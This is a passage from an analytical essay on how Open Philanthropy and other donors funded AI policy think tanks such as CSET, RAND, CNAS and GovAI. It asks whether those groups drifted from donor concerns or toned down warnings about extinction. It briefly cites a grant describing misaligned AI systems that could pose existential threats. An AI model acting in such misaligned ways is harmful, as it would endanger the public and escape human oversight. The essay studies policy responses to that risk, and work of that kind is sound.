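Most of the money came with even looser terms. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* records $5,149,398 over three years from July 2022 for work on AI policy and governance, and a later grant for the same purpose was $8,324,325. The earlier awards for Danzig, Scharre and the working group, plus a $24,350 planning grant, total about $0.9 million. So about 94% of the money went to a subject as broad as CNAS's whole AI program. In 2025 CNAS published a report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist urging stronger action against the smuggling of AI chips into China. The report fits "AI policy and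 governance", but a defense think tank would want to publish it anyway.

Another donor, Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, was explicit about existential risk in a $156,770 project grant to CNAS. Founders Pledge's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* describes the danger as misaligned AI systems that might "pose existential threats to global safety". The planned research was about protecting whistleblowers, setting up a board to review safety incidents and adapting the government's crisis plans, all of which an official could read about without having any opinion about extinction.

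CNAS also takes money from funders with other aims. In June 2024, Carnegie Corporation's grant *Center for a New American Security* renewed support for work on U.S.-China competition in new technologies, especially quantum technology. The same grant pays for unofficial talks with China and Russia about military AI. Carnegie's money helped produce the Nunn–Lugar program, and its interest in talks with rivals overlaps with Open Philanthropy's.

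### CSIS and a grant to think of projects

In September 2020 Open Philanthropy gave CSIS $118,307 to explore projects on "AI accident risk in the context of technological competition". Good Ventures' *Center for Strategic and International Studies* describes it as a planning grant. The subject is nearly the same as Danzig's, and it is closer to Open Philanthropy's concern about existential risk than CSET's early reports on immigration were.

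A planning grant pays for ideas, so CSIS did not have to publish anything. Its best-known work on AI concerns competition and the chip controls, and there is no sign that the grant caused that work or changed its direction. An organization with hundreds of employees is unlikely to change its agenda for $118,307.

Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation got a similar grant of $67,000. The planning began with accidents, but Open Philanthropy's next grant, of $365,361, was for studying hypothetical scenarios about AI and strategic stability, meaning whether nuclear-armed rivals have reasons to attack each other first. Because this was a separate grant, Open Philanthropy could accept the change of subject or stop funding the work, which it could not easily have done in the middle of a large general grant.

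### RAND and a trusted president

RAND, a research organization that has advised the US military since the 1940s, received the least restricted funding. Matheny became its president in 2022, after working at CSET and in the White House. From 2023, Open Philanthropy made gifts that he could spend as he saw fit.

| Date | Amount | How Matheny used it, or its purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | $5,500,000 | A training program in technology policy and a research fund |
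| October 2023 | $10,500,000 | The same two initiatives, RAND's graduate school and a new center for China studies |
| April 2024 | $2,500,000 | The training program and the research fund |
| July 2024 | $5,000,000 | Several initiatives |
| After July 2024 | $6,000,000 | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2,500,000 | The same four uses as in October 2023 |
| September 2025 | $10,000,000 | AI evaluation and testing |

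The October 2023 gift to RAND (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation*) and the most recent one (Longterm Wiki, *RAND*, 2026) total $42 million, more than Open Philanthropy's main grants to CHAI and GovAI combined. A separate $14 million gift went to RAND's biosecurity work.

None of the gifts' stated purposes mentions catastrophe. The research fund was meant to produce information that policymakers need "to make wise decisions about emerging technology and security priorities", and a funder who cared only about American power could have written the same sentence. The donor's concern about catastrophe appears only in the category it gave the gifts, "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

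Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed by Matheny's work at the intelligence agencies' research organization, at CSET and in the White House. It kept funding CSET after he left and later funded his new employer too. It was relying on his judgment about which subjects were useful, and he chose China as one of them.

RAND has also done work that addresses the donor's fears more directly. Its researchers have advised AI companies on how to prevent theft of their models and tested whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. Both concern what Karnofsky called misuse, but RAND could present them as ordinary security research because its usual clients also worry about theft and biological weapons. Journalists have criticized the donor's influence through RAND, but the terms of these gifts gave Open Philanthropy little formal control over what Matheny did with them.

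### Do project grants keep recipients closer?

A donor's reasons are easier to see in project grants than in general grants, because a donor has to explain why it wants a particular project but can fund an organization just because it thinks the organization is good. GovAI allows the clearest comparison, since Open Philanthropy gave it both kinds of grant. Open Philanthropy gave $50,532 for a workshop on ideas for governing computing power "that could reduce existential risk from artificial intelligence". When it made a general grant of $2.5 million, it described GovAI as a group that "conducts research on AI governance and helps build the AI governance research community".

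The work also stayed closer to the donor's purpose, at least in Danzig's case. But Open Philanthropy had chosen an author who agreed with it and had already written most of what it was paying for. Someone else with the same $260,000 could have produced a report on how to keep America's technological lead. The close match is therefore partly due to the donor's choice of author, and the terms of the grant may have added little.

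A grant for a specific project can also amount to general support. If a think tank already plans to spend $100,000 of its own money on a study of AI accidents and a donor covers the cost, the think tank still produces the study but can spend its $100,000 on something else, such as a paper on shipbuilding. This is less likely for work that nobody else would have paid for, such as a meeting of American, Russian and Chinese experts.

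The people running a group seem to influence what it publishes more than the terms of its grants do. GovAI got mostly general support, yet about half of its 2025 publications were on frontier rules, weapons and general AI risk. CNAS got millions of dollars for a stated subject and was free to concentrate on China within it. GovAI's founders and board shared Open Philanthropy's concern about existential risk, while CNAS was funded partly because it was a respected defense institution whose standing did not depend on sharing that concern. If Open Philanthropy had given CNAS general support and GovAI money for AI policy, the two groups would probably have published much the same work.

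A funder that wanted every paper to be about catastrophe could limit itself to small projects, but it would have to know which ones to ask for. Muehlhauser said in 2021 that he and his colleagues did not know this. The funder would also give up the training programs and contacts that an organization builds when it can plan several years ahead. The Wilson Center received $400,000 for a series of seminars, and the donor cared less about the topic of any single seminar than about finding influential experts and strengthening their position, which it hoped the grant would do. Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center* quotes the donor describing this aim as "a key component of our AI policy grantmaking strategy".

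### Grantees who disagree

Open Philanthropy has funded organizations that give governments conflicting advice, including the Center for AI Safety and RAND. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that rival countries deter each other from racing to build superintelligence by being ready to sabotage each other's AI projects. They compared this to nuclear deterrence. Three RAND researchers replied the same month that the comparison was weak and that the scheme could make a crisis more dangerous. Both sides were trying to prevent a catastrophic war over AI.

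The grantees differ less sharply on chip exports. CNAS and CSET have published arguments for tighter control of the supply of chips or chipmaking equipment to China. GovAI spent part of 2025 advising American policymakers on export promotion, which means helping American companies sell AI technology abroad. A government can do both by selling to allies and refusing to sell to China, but the two policies conflict over countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which want American chips and also do business with China. GovAI's Amelia Michael estimated that a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center would cost about as much there as in the United States, which weakens the case for building in the Emirates to save money. She called her estimates provisional because there was so little public data.

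Jeffrey Ding, who sits on GovAI's board with Toner, has argued that countries become powerful by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy. If he is right, refusing to sell China the best chips may matter less than how quickly ordinary Chinese firms learn to use AI. Flynn and Khan's early papers for CSET put far more weight on cutting off China's chip supply. Toner is in between, since she supports controls on chipmaking equipment but also expects AI to spread gradually.

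The newest dispute is about how fast AI should take over AI research. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" this automation through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that Caleb Watney co-founded before Coefficient Giving hired him, assessed each claim in the employees' argument. Among other things, it recommended that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for managing the risks and on ways to verify what others are doing. Open Philanthropy's leaders had written in 2025 that democracies must keep their lead over authoritarian countries. An agreement to slow down would need some cooperation from China, and grantees who have spent years explaining how to stay ahead of China may find it hard to support one.

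## Did the centers' agendas change after the money arrived?

If mission drift explains the gap, a center's work should have moved away from its donor's concern after the money arrived. CSET is the best test case because it has changed directors twice, Open Philanthropy's large grants to it were due to run out in 2025, and it has published enough about its staff, donors and research to date the changes. CHAI offers less to compare because its founder is still in charge and the donor more than doubled its annual funding in 2021.

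### Why organizations drift

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) argues that organizations change to satisfy whoever supplies what they need to survive. A supplier has more power if the organization badly needs the resource, if the supplier can freely decide who gets it, and if nobody else offers it. Open Philanthropy had all three advantages over CSET in 2019.

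In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), an archival study of the NAACP, Megan Ming Francis describes how a donor changed the American civil rights organization's agenda. The NAACP concentrated on lynching and mob violence in the early 20th century. In the 1920s the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, became an important donor, and Francis argues that it used its money to push the NAACP toward education instead. This kind of drift moves an organization toward its donor's priorities. On this account, CSET should have moved from chips and immigration toward catastrophe. If it moved the other way, it must have needed something from someone other than the donor.

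Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organizations in the same field grow alike partly because those unsure what to do copy others that seem successful or respected. People with similar training also carry the same habits from one employer to the next. If this happened to CSET, it should have started out unusual and come to resemble the older Washington defense think tanks, especially after hiring from the same agencies.

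Goal displacement happens when people begin to treat a means as the end. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the sociologist Robert Merton described officials who follow a rule even when it defeats the rule's purpose. At CSET, staff might start counting briefings and citations as successes and lose interest in whether these make accidents or arms races less likely.

### Matheny's departure

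In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote that if Jason Matheny left CSET, it would need to reconsider its support for CSET's plans and its "alignment" with them. CSET announced on March 8, 2021 that he was joining the White House, according to Nextgov's *Biden’s Latest Tech Appointments* (2021), and Dewey Murdick, CSET's director of data science, became interim director. Matheny then hired Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's cybersecurity project, to work on AI policy in the White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

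Five months after the announcement, Open Philanthropy recommended the $38.92 million grant. The event that had worried the donor had happened, but it paid anyway. It did not mention the change of director in its grant record, which is only a few sentences long.

The donor could have privately reconsidered and decided that CSET had capable leaders. Murdick and Helen Toner were among the founding staff who had impressed it in 2019, and Murdick had worked at the intelligence research agency that Matheny once led. Matheny's new job was also the kind of result the grant was meant to produce. When CSET announced the new money, it noted that former staff were working for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. A grant this large takes time to arrange, so the talks may have begun while Matheny was still there.

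Murdick told The Hoya that the launch grant had been a risk and that the new one was "validation funding". The launch grant averaged $11 million a year. The August grant added about $13 million a year for three years, though CSET planned to make the combined money last through 2025. The renewal suggests that the donor did not think CSET was drifting. It is better evidence about Matheny's years than about Murdick's, because Murdick had been in charge for only five months, too short a time for much drift.

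Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Toner for ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), has a theory that CSET exists only because of Matheny. He thinks the funders were not concerned about the security risks of China's progress in AI until someone they trusted persuaded them. If he is right, CSET's first director brought an interest in China from the start, which is evidence that the center's agenda did not drift.

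His theory also suggests that Open Philanthropy's enthusiasm for CSET should have faded after Matheny left. It had not faded by August 2021, when the donor made another award to CSET. It may have faded later, because that is the last CSET award Open Philanthropy lists alongside the launch grant, and it gave RAND $42 million after Matheny became RAND's president.

Toner replaced Murdick as head of CSET on September 2, 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). CSET still called her interim in April 2026 but has since dropped the word from her biography. All three directors were on the founding team, and Toner had worked for the donor.

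### Who pays for CSET now?

CSET's fifth-anniversary report (2023) lists thirteen donors in brackets by gift size, and only Open Philanthropy gave more than $100 million. The other twelve gave between $5 million and $22 million in total, depending on where each gift fell within its bracket, so Open Philanthropy's share was between about 82% and 95%.

Murdick wrote in the same report that CSET would spend 2024 "diversifying our funding and research". Pfeffer and Salancik thought organizations try to escape dependence on a single supplier, which for CSET would mean finding other donors. A later, undated list in CSET's *Funding Policy* has thirty names, seventeen of them new. Ten of the new ones are technology or defense companies or bodies linked to them, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Scale AI, the defense contractor Leidos, Google's charitable arm, and a safety fund run by the Frontier Model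 Forum, a group of leading AI companies.

CSET publishes each year's donors the following year, so the best guide to its 2026 funding is the 2025 list in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Craig Falls, an individual donor, and Google.org each gave $1 million or more. Eric Schmidt, the Hewlett Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation and the Smith Richardson Foundation each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Apple, Leidos and Forterra gave smaller amounts. Nvidia and Richard Danzig each gave less than $15,000. Danzig's warning about superiority had helped persuade Open Philanthropy to start CSET, but Open Philanthropy is not on the list.

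The 2025 gifts to CSET total about $2.4 million if every donor gave the minimum for its bracket. Open Philanthropy's grants averaged $14.6 million a year over the seven years they were meant to cover. Either Falls and Google.org gave far more than $1 million, CSET was still spending its 2021 money, or it now has much less to spend.

Open Philanthropy was still naming CSET among its successes in 2025, so its funding of the center may have lapsed for reasons other than unhappiness with a change in agenda. CSET may have wanted to stop relying on one donor, and that donor's name had become a political liability. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz complained that AI fellows in federal agencies might be serving their organizations' funders, and he named Dustin Moskovitz, according to the Washington Examiner. CSET needs Republicans in Congress to listen to it, and in 2025 John Moolenaar, the chairman of the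 House committee on China, was the main speaker at one of its conferences.

A second large donor, the Hewlett Foundation, did little to change CSET's agenda. The foundation's *Georgetown University For The CyberAI Program* records a $2 million grant in November 2019, within CSET's first year, to create a team on AI and cybersecurity. Buchanan and another cybersecurity specialist, Michael Sulmeyer, were already on the founding staff, so the grant expanded an existing interest. Hewlett gave $3 million more in March 2022 and added disinformation to the planned subjects, but CSET had published research on AI and disinformation ten months earlier. Both grants also covered accidents or unusual failures in AI systems used for cyber operations, which is close to what Open Philanthropy feared.

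Hewlett later reduced its support for CSET from about $1 million a year to a single one-year grant of $275,000 for the center's general work. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University For The Center For Security And Emerging Technology* dates the grant to October 2024.

The new corporate donors could have more influence on CSET's work if it comes to depend on them. Nvidia sells the chips whose export CSET studies, and Leidos and Forterra sell to the military that CSET advises. So far there is little sign that CSET defers to its donors. In November 2025 CSET's Hanna Dohmen told CNBC that American and allied export controls on chipmaking equipment were holding back Chinese chipmakers, and CSET says its research on Chinese military purchases informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China. Nvidia's gift is also too small to give it much influence. Google's is larger, but CSET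 held a workshop with Google DeepMind in July 2023, before any Google body appeared on its donor list, so the shared interest seems to have come before the money.

### What CSET studied then and now

The table sets examples of CSET's early work beside its later work on the same subjects.

| Subject | 2019–2021 | 2023–2024 | 2025–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Government spending on AI research | American investment in Chinese AI companies | Nearly 3,000 AI contracts with the Chinese military |
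| Chips | Export controls on equipment | Chinese access to restricted chips through cloud services | China's progress in making its own chips |
| Workers | Immigration of AI researchers | Cybersecurity education | Where people with AI and cyber skills train and where employers need them |
| Accidents and harm | How ordinary AI systems fail | A scheme for classifying real-world harms | How AI causes harm |
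| The most advanced systems | Disinformation written by language models | Workshops on frontier AI and on agents | AI that automates AI research |

Most rows show little change in agenda, apart from keeping up with events. CSET also had security specialists from the start. Its founding staff included a former chief judge of the military appeals court, a former Pentagon official, and the China analyst William Hannas. In October 2025 CSET added an advisory board that includes Alan Estevez, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department, but people with similar backgrounds had helped start the organization.

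DiMaggio and Powell's idea fits CSET's history poorly for the same reason, and Toner thinks much of the copying went the other way. She told ChinaTalk that one of CSET's founding goals was to show think tanks a different way to operate. She noted that RAND now has a large program on technology and security and that CSIS publishes more translations and data graphics. She was praising her own organization, though, and Matheny may have taken the model to RAND himself. CSET may be following RAND on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Toner said she was glad that RAND was studying AGI, at a time when CSET had only begun to hire for that work.

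There is some evidence for goal displacement at CSET, but informing officials was already its stated purpose in January 2019. Only the donor treated that as a means to something else, so CSET had no further goal to lose sight of. CSET's 2023 report counted more than 300 briefings and more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers". In the ChinaTalk interview, Toner's examples of success included an explainer on the differences between generative AI, large language models and foundation models, which had influenced an agency's choice of words in a policy document. Neither the counts nor the explainer shows whether officials became more careful about accidents or arms races.

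CSET's work on safety provides the best evidence of drift away from the donor's concern. In 2023 one of its five lines of research, called Assessment, started from the idea that AI systems are "failure-prone, unreliable, and opaque", and covered accidents, testing and standards. The team that did similar work in 2025, now called Governance, described its achievements in terms of international competition. It had testified on how to protect American advantages over China in advanced AI, and for 2026 it planned to study how good governance could make democracies more competitive.

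CSET also ran a program called Foundational Research Grants, which paid outside scientists to work on questions such as how to ensure that increasingly general AI systems operate as intended. Toner led it, and it was probably the part of CSET closest to what Open Philanthropy feared. In 2024 one of its grantees, the nonprofit OpenMined, helped the British government test Anthropic's AI without exposing the company's secrets, according to CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). CSET described the program in its 2023 and 2024 reports but did not list it among its teams in the 2025 report. CSET may have ended the program or merged it with other work.

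### The turn to frontier AI

CSET's work on the most advanced AI systems has moved toward its donor's concern. In 2019 Toner called AI that could reason as broadly as humans a subject for weekend reading, but in July 2025 CSET held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research. AI companies already use their systems to help build the next generation. If those systems could do most of the work, each generation might arrive sooner than the last, and Toner gave the example of ten years of progress in six months. She thought governments would struggle because they would have no time to form a commission and debate its report. Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI included systems that could do everything human scientists do, so CSET was now studying a possible route to what its donor feared.

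CSET published the workshop's conclusions in January 2026. The participants disagreed strongly, so CSET set out where they agreed, where they really differed, and what data would help settle the question. Toner told ChinaTalk that CSET would not be predicting AGI by 2027. Her own best guess was that AI would remain very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, which would slow progress and give governments time to adapt. The donor, by contrast, thinks transformative AI may be only a few years away.

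The change is also limited. Toner said that most of her staff were not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that such AI is coming soon and will change everything. CSET was hiring one person to work on frontier AI. In her letter in the 2025 report, she listed the security and governance of frontier AI as one of four priorities for 2026. The others were the American and Chinese technology industries, the use of AI by the US military and intelligence agencies, and a project that uses language models to map scientific research.

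Events in AI explain the timing better than money does. CSET's income from Open Philanthropy rose in 2021, but its first workshop on frontier AI was in July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The workshop on agents followed in 2024, as companies began to build systems that could act on a user's behalf. Toner gave the same explanation in the ChinaTalk interview. She said that two years earlier there had been a giant gulf between the systems people could test and the hypothetical ones they worried about, but that it had narrowed enough for CSET to study current systems and extrapolate from them with its usual evidence-based methods.

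Money could still have played some part. CSET turned to automated research in the last year that the donor's grants were meant to cover, when it had good reason to please a funder whose AI budget was growing quickly. The Frontier Model Forum's safety fund also gave CSET between $200,000 and $499,999 at some point after the 2023 list. But the 2023 workshop came too early to be explained by either the expiring grants or the safety fund's money, and a center trying hard to win back its main donor would probably have made frontier AI more than one priority in four.

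Toner probably contributed to the change. The grants program she led had co-hosted the workshop on agents, and she told ChinaTalk that she comes from the AI safety community. When she became director, an interest that had belonged mainly to her program became a priority for the whole center. CSET's frontier work therefore depends somewhat on her, much as Open Philanthropy once thought the whole center depended on Matheny.

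CSET depends on its readers for most of its other subjects. It says in its funding policy that its research agenda comes partly from policymakers' questions and partly from its staff's ideas. Pfeffer and Salancik's argument also applies to resources other than money, and a think tank needs officials' attention as much as it needs grants. Open Philanthropy asked for little in return for its money, while officials kept asking about China. That would explain why CSET kept working on China and chips for years, even though the donor paying for most of its work had other worries. The workshop on automated AI research is an exception. Toner wrote that the subject was "largely absent from policy conversations" when CSET took it up.

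## Do funded groups avoid talk of extinction in order to be taken seriously?

A center that depends on officials' attention has a reason to leave extinction out of its reports, even if its staff worry about it. People who suspect centers of doing this may mean that a center picks subjects officials already care about, that it gives a mainstream reason for work it does for another reason, or that its staff hide what they believe.

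Centers pick subjects to suit their audience, as CSET openly does. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small lobbying group founded in 2023, did this too, although it told policymakers bluntly that extinction risk was the motive for its proposals. It held panels for congressional staff on AI and music and on AI and education because staffers already cared about those subjects. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that the main purpose of these events was to meet staffers who would otherwise never have heard of the group.

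There is some written evidence of people giving mainstream reasons for work they do with another aim, but most of it concerns donors. Founders Pledge, for example, gave existential risk as its reason for a grant to CNAS, but this doesn't show that anyone at CNAS privately shares that reason. In 2021 Muehlhauser advised longtermists to build credibility first, which comes closer, but nobody knows how many people took up ordinary policy work because of his advice.

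The claim that staff hide their beliefs rests almost entirely on anecdote and inference, and the public statements of the centers' leaders mostly count against it. Russell has campaigned on the danger for years, and Dafoe put extinction in GovAI's founding agenda. Toner, who has called concern about superintelligence a still insular belief, says that most of her staff don't expect such AI soon. Someone hiding a belief might say the same, but most people in Washington don't expect human extinction, and a think tank that hires from government agencies will employ many of them.

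An analyst who fears extinction also doesn't deceive anyone just by leaving that fear out of a paper on chip smuggling, because omitting a belief is different from denying it. The omission matters more if readers would have treated the advice differently had they known about the fear. Suppose an official supports export controls to keep America ahead, and the analyst supports them to buy time for a treaty with China. They agree until China offers a treaty, when the official learns that the analyst had a different goal all along.

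### The 2025 dispute over candor

In 2025, people who agreed about the danger argued in public about how bluntly to describe it. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for bluntness in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, shortly before publishing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares thought that softened language was useless at best, because it drew attention away from the real problem, and harmful at worst, because listeners can often tell when a speaker is holding something back. He also thought that speakers who seem ashamed of the worry teach their listeners to find it shameful.

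Soares's best story is about a dinner with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern any of them raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and that this could start in as little as three years. If the story is typical, some advocates are hiding a belief from officials who already hold it. However, Soares could not share the details of such dinners, and he did not say where the guests worked.

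He also disagreed with a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that, in Soares's summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to say explicitly that AI could cause extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. The friend concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares concluded that politicians had taken it for an ordinary attempt to regulate a new industry, perhaps for the benefit of the big companies. He found this understandable, because he thought people who really expected everyone to die would not ask for annual reports. He admitted that the veto was consistent with both views.

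He thought the reception of the book was better evidence. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to comment on it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 said the endorsements did not quite fit their view of what Washington would accept, but added that bluntness working in 2025 did not mean it would have worked in 2023.

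Seven is a small number, but Soares did report how many people he had asked. The response from politicians is less encouraging for him. Most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it in public. They were reticent too, and they presumably know something about the political risk of saying such things to voters. Endorsing a book also commits a person to much less than voting for a bill.

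Yudkowsky had a similar complaint about effective altruists. They tend to say that it is hard to predict whether superintelligence would kill everyone, but that the chance is worryingly high and the world is unprepared. He thought they put it this way largely because it is acceptable in polite company.

Muehlhauser answered him in a personal post, which showed that his view was closer to Yudkowsky's than his published grantmaking essays might suggest. He wrote that since 2010 he had believed, from his own reasoning, that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose nearly all power over their lives. He became more agnostic when he also gave weight to other thoughtful people's opinions and to comparable cases from the past, and on that broader view he had not always thought this outcome probable. He said he and Yudkowsky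 differed over how confident anyone can be about the effects of a poorly understood technology in poorly understood future circumstances.

If he is right, much of what looks like softening is honest doubt. Some of Soares's readers suggested how an official could mistake one for the other. Two speakers who put the risk at about 25% and about 90% would both want to stop a project that dangerous, but they might spend the meeting on their disagreement and leave the official with an impression of vagueness. Another reader doubted that this happened much and knew nobody who spoke timidly to officials for that reason. Someone else found that very hard to believe, since few people can speak with full conviction when the stakes feel high. One reader admitted to having been more cautious in public than he or she now wished, partly because others had advised caution. That is direct evidence that some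 people held back, though it is only one person's account and does not involve a funded center.

Muehlhauser encouraged people who agreed with Yudkowsky to argue loudly and often, because he thought a lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. But he doubted that argument alone could achieve much while AI had automated so little of the economy and caused so few deaths. He wrote that most of the concrete progress came from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples were the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft European code of practice, AI companies' own safety policies, the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and some technical research.

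Muehlhauser's examples are open to question. The export controls may have made an arms race more likely, and the companies' own policies have proved easy to change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Muehlhauser also conceded that many of the people who did the quiet work had read the public warnings years before. His argument supports paying for quiet work, but it doesn't show that this work would have happened without the public warnings.

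### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP came closest to testing the blunt approach in Washington. It began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. It wanted a federal authority that could license advanced AI systems, monitor the hardware and shut down a project in an emergency, and it described this as building a "stop button". By spring 2025 it had ten employees and had held 406 meetings with congressional offices.

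The reaction Green-Lowe got depended on what he asked for. When he brought up a ban or pause on superintelligence research, staffers gave him "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended. When he asked for mandatory safety audits, they invited him back to meet more senior people, and three offices accepted his changes to their bills. He thought a worldwide moratorium would protect people better if governments could enforce one, but he saw no way to help bring it about. In April 2025, CAIP rewrote its model bill to appeal more to Republicans, giving private auditors a larger role and the bureaucracy a smaller one.

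CAIP was candid about its motive and moderate in its demands. Soares wanted both candor and strong demands, and would probably say that a mild bill undermines a frightening warning. Green-Lowe's experience suggests that it was the strong demand that ended meetings, since many of the same offices listened politely when he talked about catastrophe. But he was raising money when he wrote this, and Washington etiquette kept him from naming the offices that had accepted his changes.

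That spring CAIP had about $150,000 left and needed about $1.6 million a year. In 2024 several donors had written six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. In 2025 Open Philanthropy and at least seven other funders turned the group down, and it closed that year. Green-Lowe said that none of them offered a specific criticism. Some told him that other projects looked more promising or that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer.

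CAIP's closure is weak evidence that donors punish candor. MIRI, one of the funders that turned CAIP down, was urging everyone to be blunter, so it can hardly have objected to bluntness. Jaan Tallinn, who also gives to GovAI, had supported CAIP and has paid for groups that want to slow AI down. A former employee blamed part of the trouble on CAIP's own mistakes, mainly hiring too fast and losing two founders early, and said that several people familiar with the funders gave the same explanation.

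It is better evidence about what they think of lobbying. Green-Lowe complained that people worried about AI spent five to ten times as long proposing policies as drafting them. He argued for paying advocates because staffers have very little time for AI, and nobody in Congress will turn a research paper into a bill unless somebody keeps asking. He thought the movement had already missed one chance, in spring 2023, when Congress was alarmed about AI and nobody had a concrete bill to offer. The former employee guessed that about 2.5% of spending on AI safety, or $20 million a year, went to direct advocacy. The guess is very rough, because funders don't publish all their grants. By Green-Lowe's figures, Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024.

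Some of this imbalance comes from tax law. In the United States, a charity that takes deductible donations can do only a limited amount of lobbying, and many foundations cannot give to groups like CAIP that do more. That would explain why a think tank does not campaign for a bill, but not why it is silent about extinction, which the law lets charities discuss freely.

### What experiments on wording have found

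Critics often say that talk about existential risk distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They published their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in style from affecting the answers.

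The table gives the average effect of reading the existential-risk headlines, compared with reading nothing. The last column is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
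| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| How serious present harms would be | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How serious present harms would be | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| How likely present harms are | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
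| How likely present harms are | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines raised concern about existential harm by roughly 6% or 7% of the scale's length. The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, so a speaker who wants immediate agreement still has some reason to start with present harms.

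A center that avoids the word "extinction" is presumably worried about its reputation, but Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured what people thought about AI, not what they thought of the person warning them. The experiments also provide little evidence about institutions. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), points out that talk of existential risk could still draw money, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms even if ordinary readers keep both in mind.

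A stronger warning had a larger effect in one respect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions, and reports little or no immediate effect. But the researchers also gave 97 of their 815 American participants excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI to nuclear weapons. These readers then had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times as probable if opinions had changed as if they had not. The readers also lost some confidence in safety testing (the equivalent ratio was about 37), while the result for fear of losing control of AI was inconclusive.

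The findings suggest that a text's substance matters more than its wording, so a center may gain little by replacing an alarming phrase with a bland one if it makes the same claim. A frightening text may also weaken faith in testing, the remedy that many donors and centers favor, because readers who think AI is that dangerous may doubt that any test could make it safe. But Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and asked them different questions about testing before and after the reading.

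Officials are harder to study, and *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that there are relatively few surveys of them. In a large field experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. The emails gave a story, expert information or just a description of the think tank, and presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The competition story was about rivalry with China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a face recognition error. The researchers counted who clicked on a link, signed up for a webinar or attended it.

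*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that, in emails to state legislators, expert information raised engagement by 28% over a plain description, and stories raised it by 34%. Among legislators of both parties, emails about ethics did as well as emails about competition. So talking about China brought no special advantage, at least with state legislators. A think tank that gives up its real subject to talk about rivalry might get as much attention by keeping to it.

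This evidence is limited. The researchers sent the emails in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and none of the emails mentioned extinction. They went to state legislators, whereas CSET's readers work at the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. Clicking also takes an official almost no effort. No experiment here compared security language with safety language. A useful test would give officials the same author's briefing on chip security, with or without a paragraph on human extinction, and then ask whether they trusted the author and would invite the author back.

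### What reticence can cost

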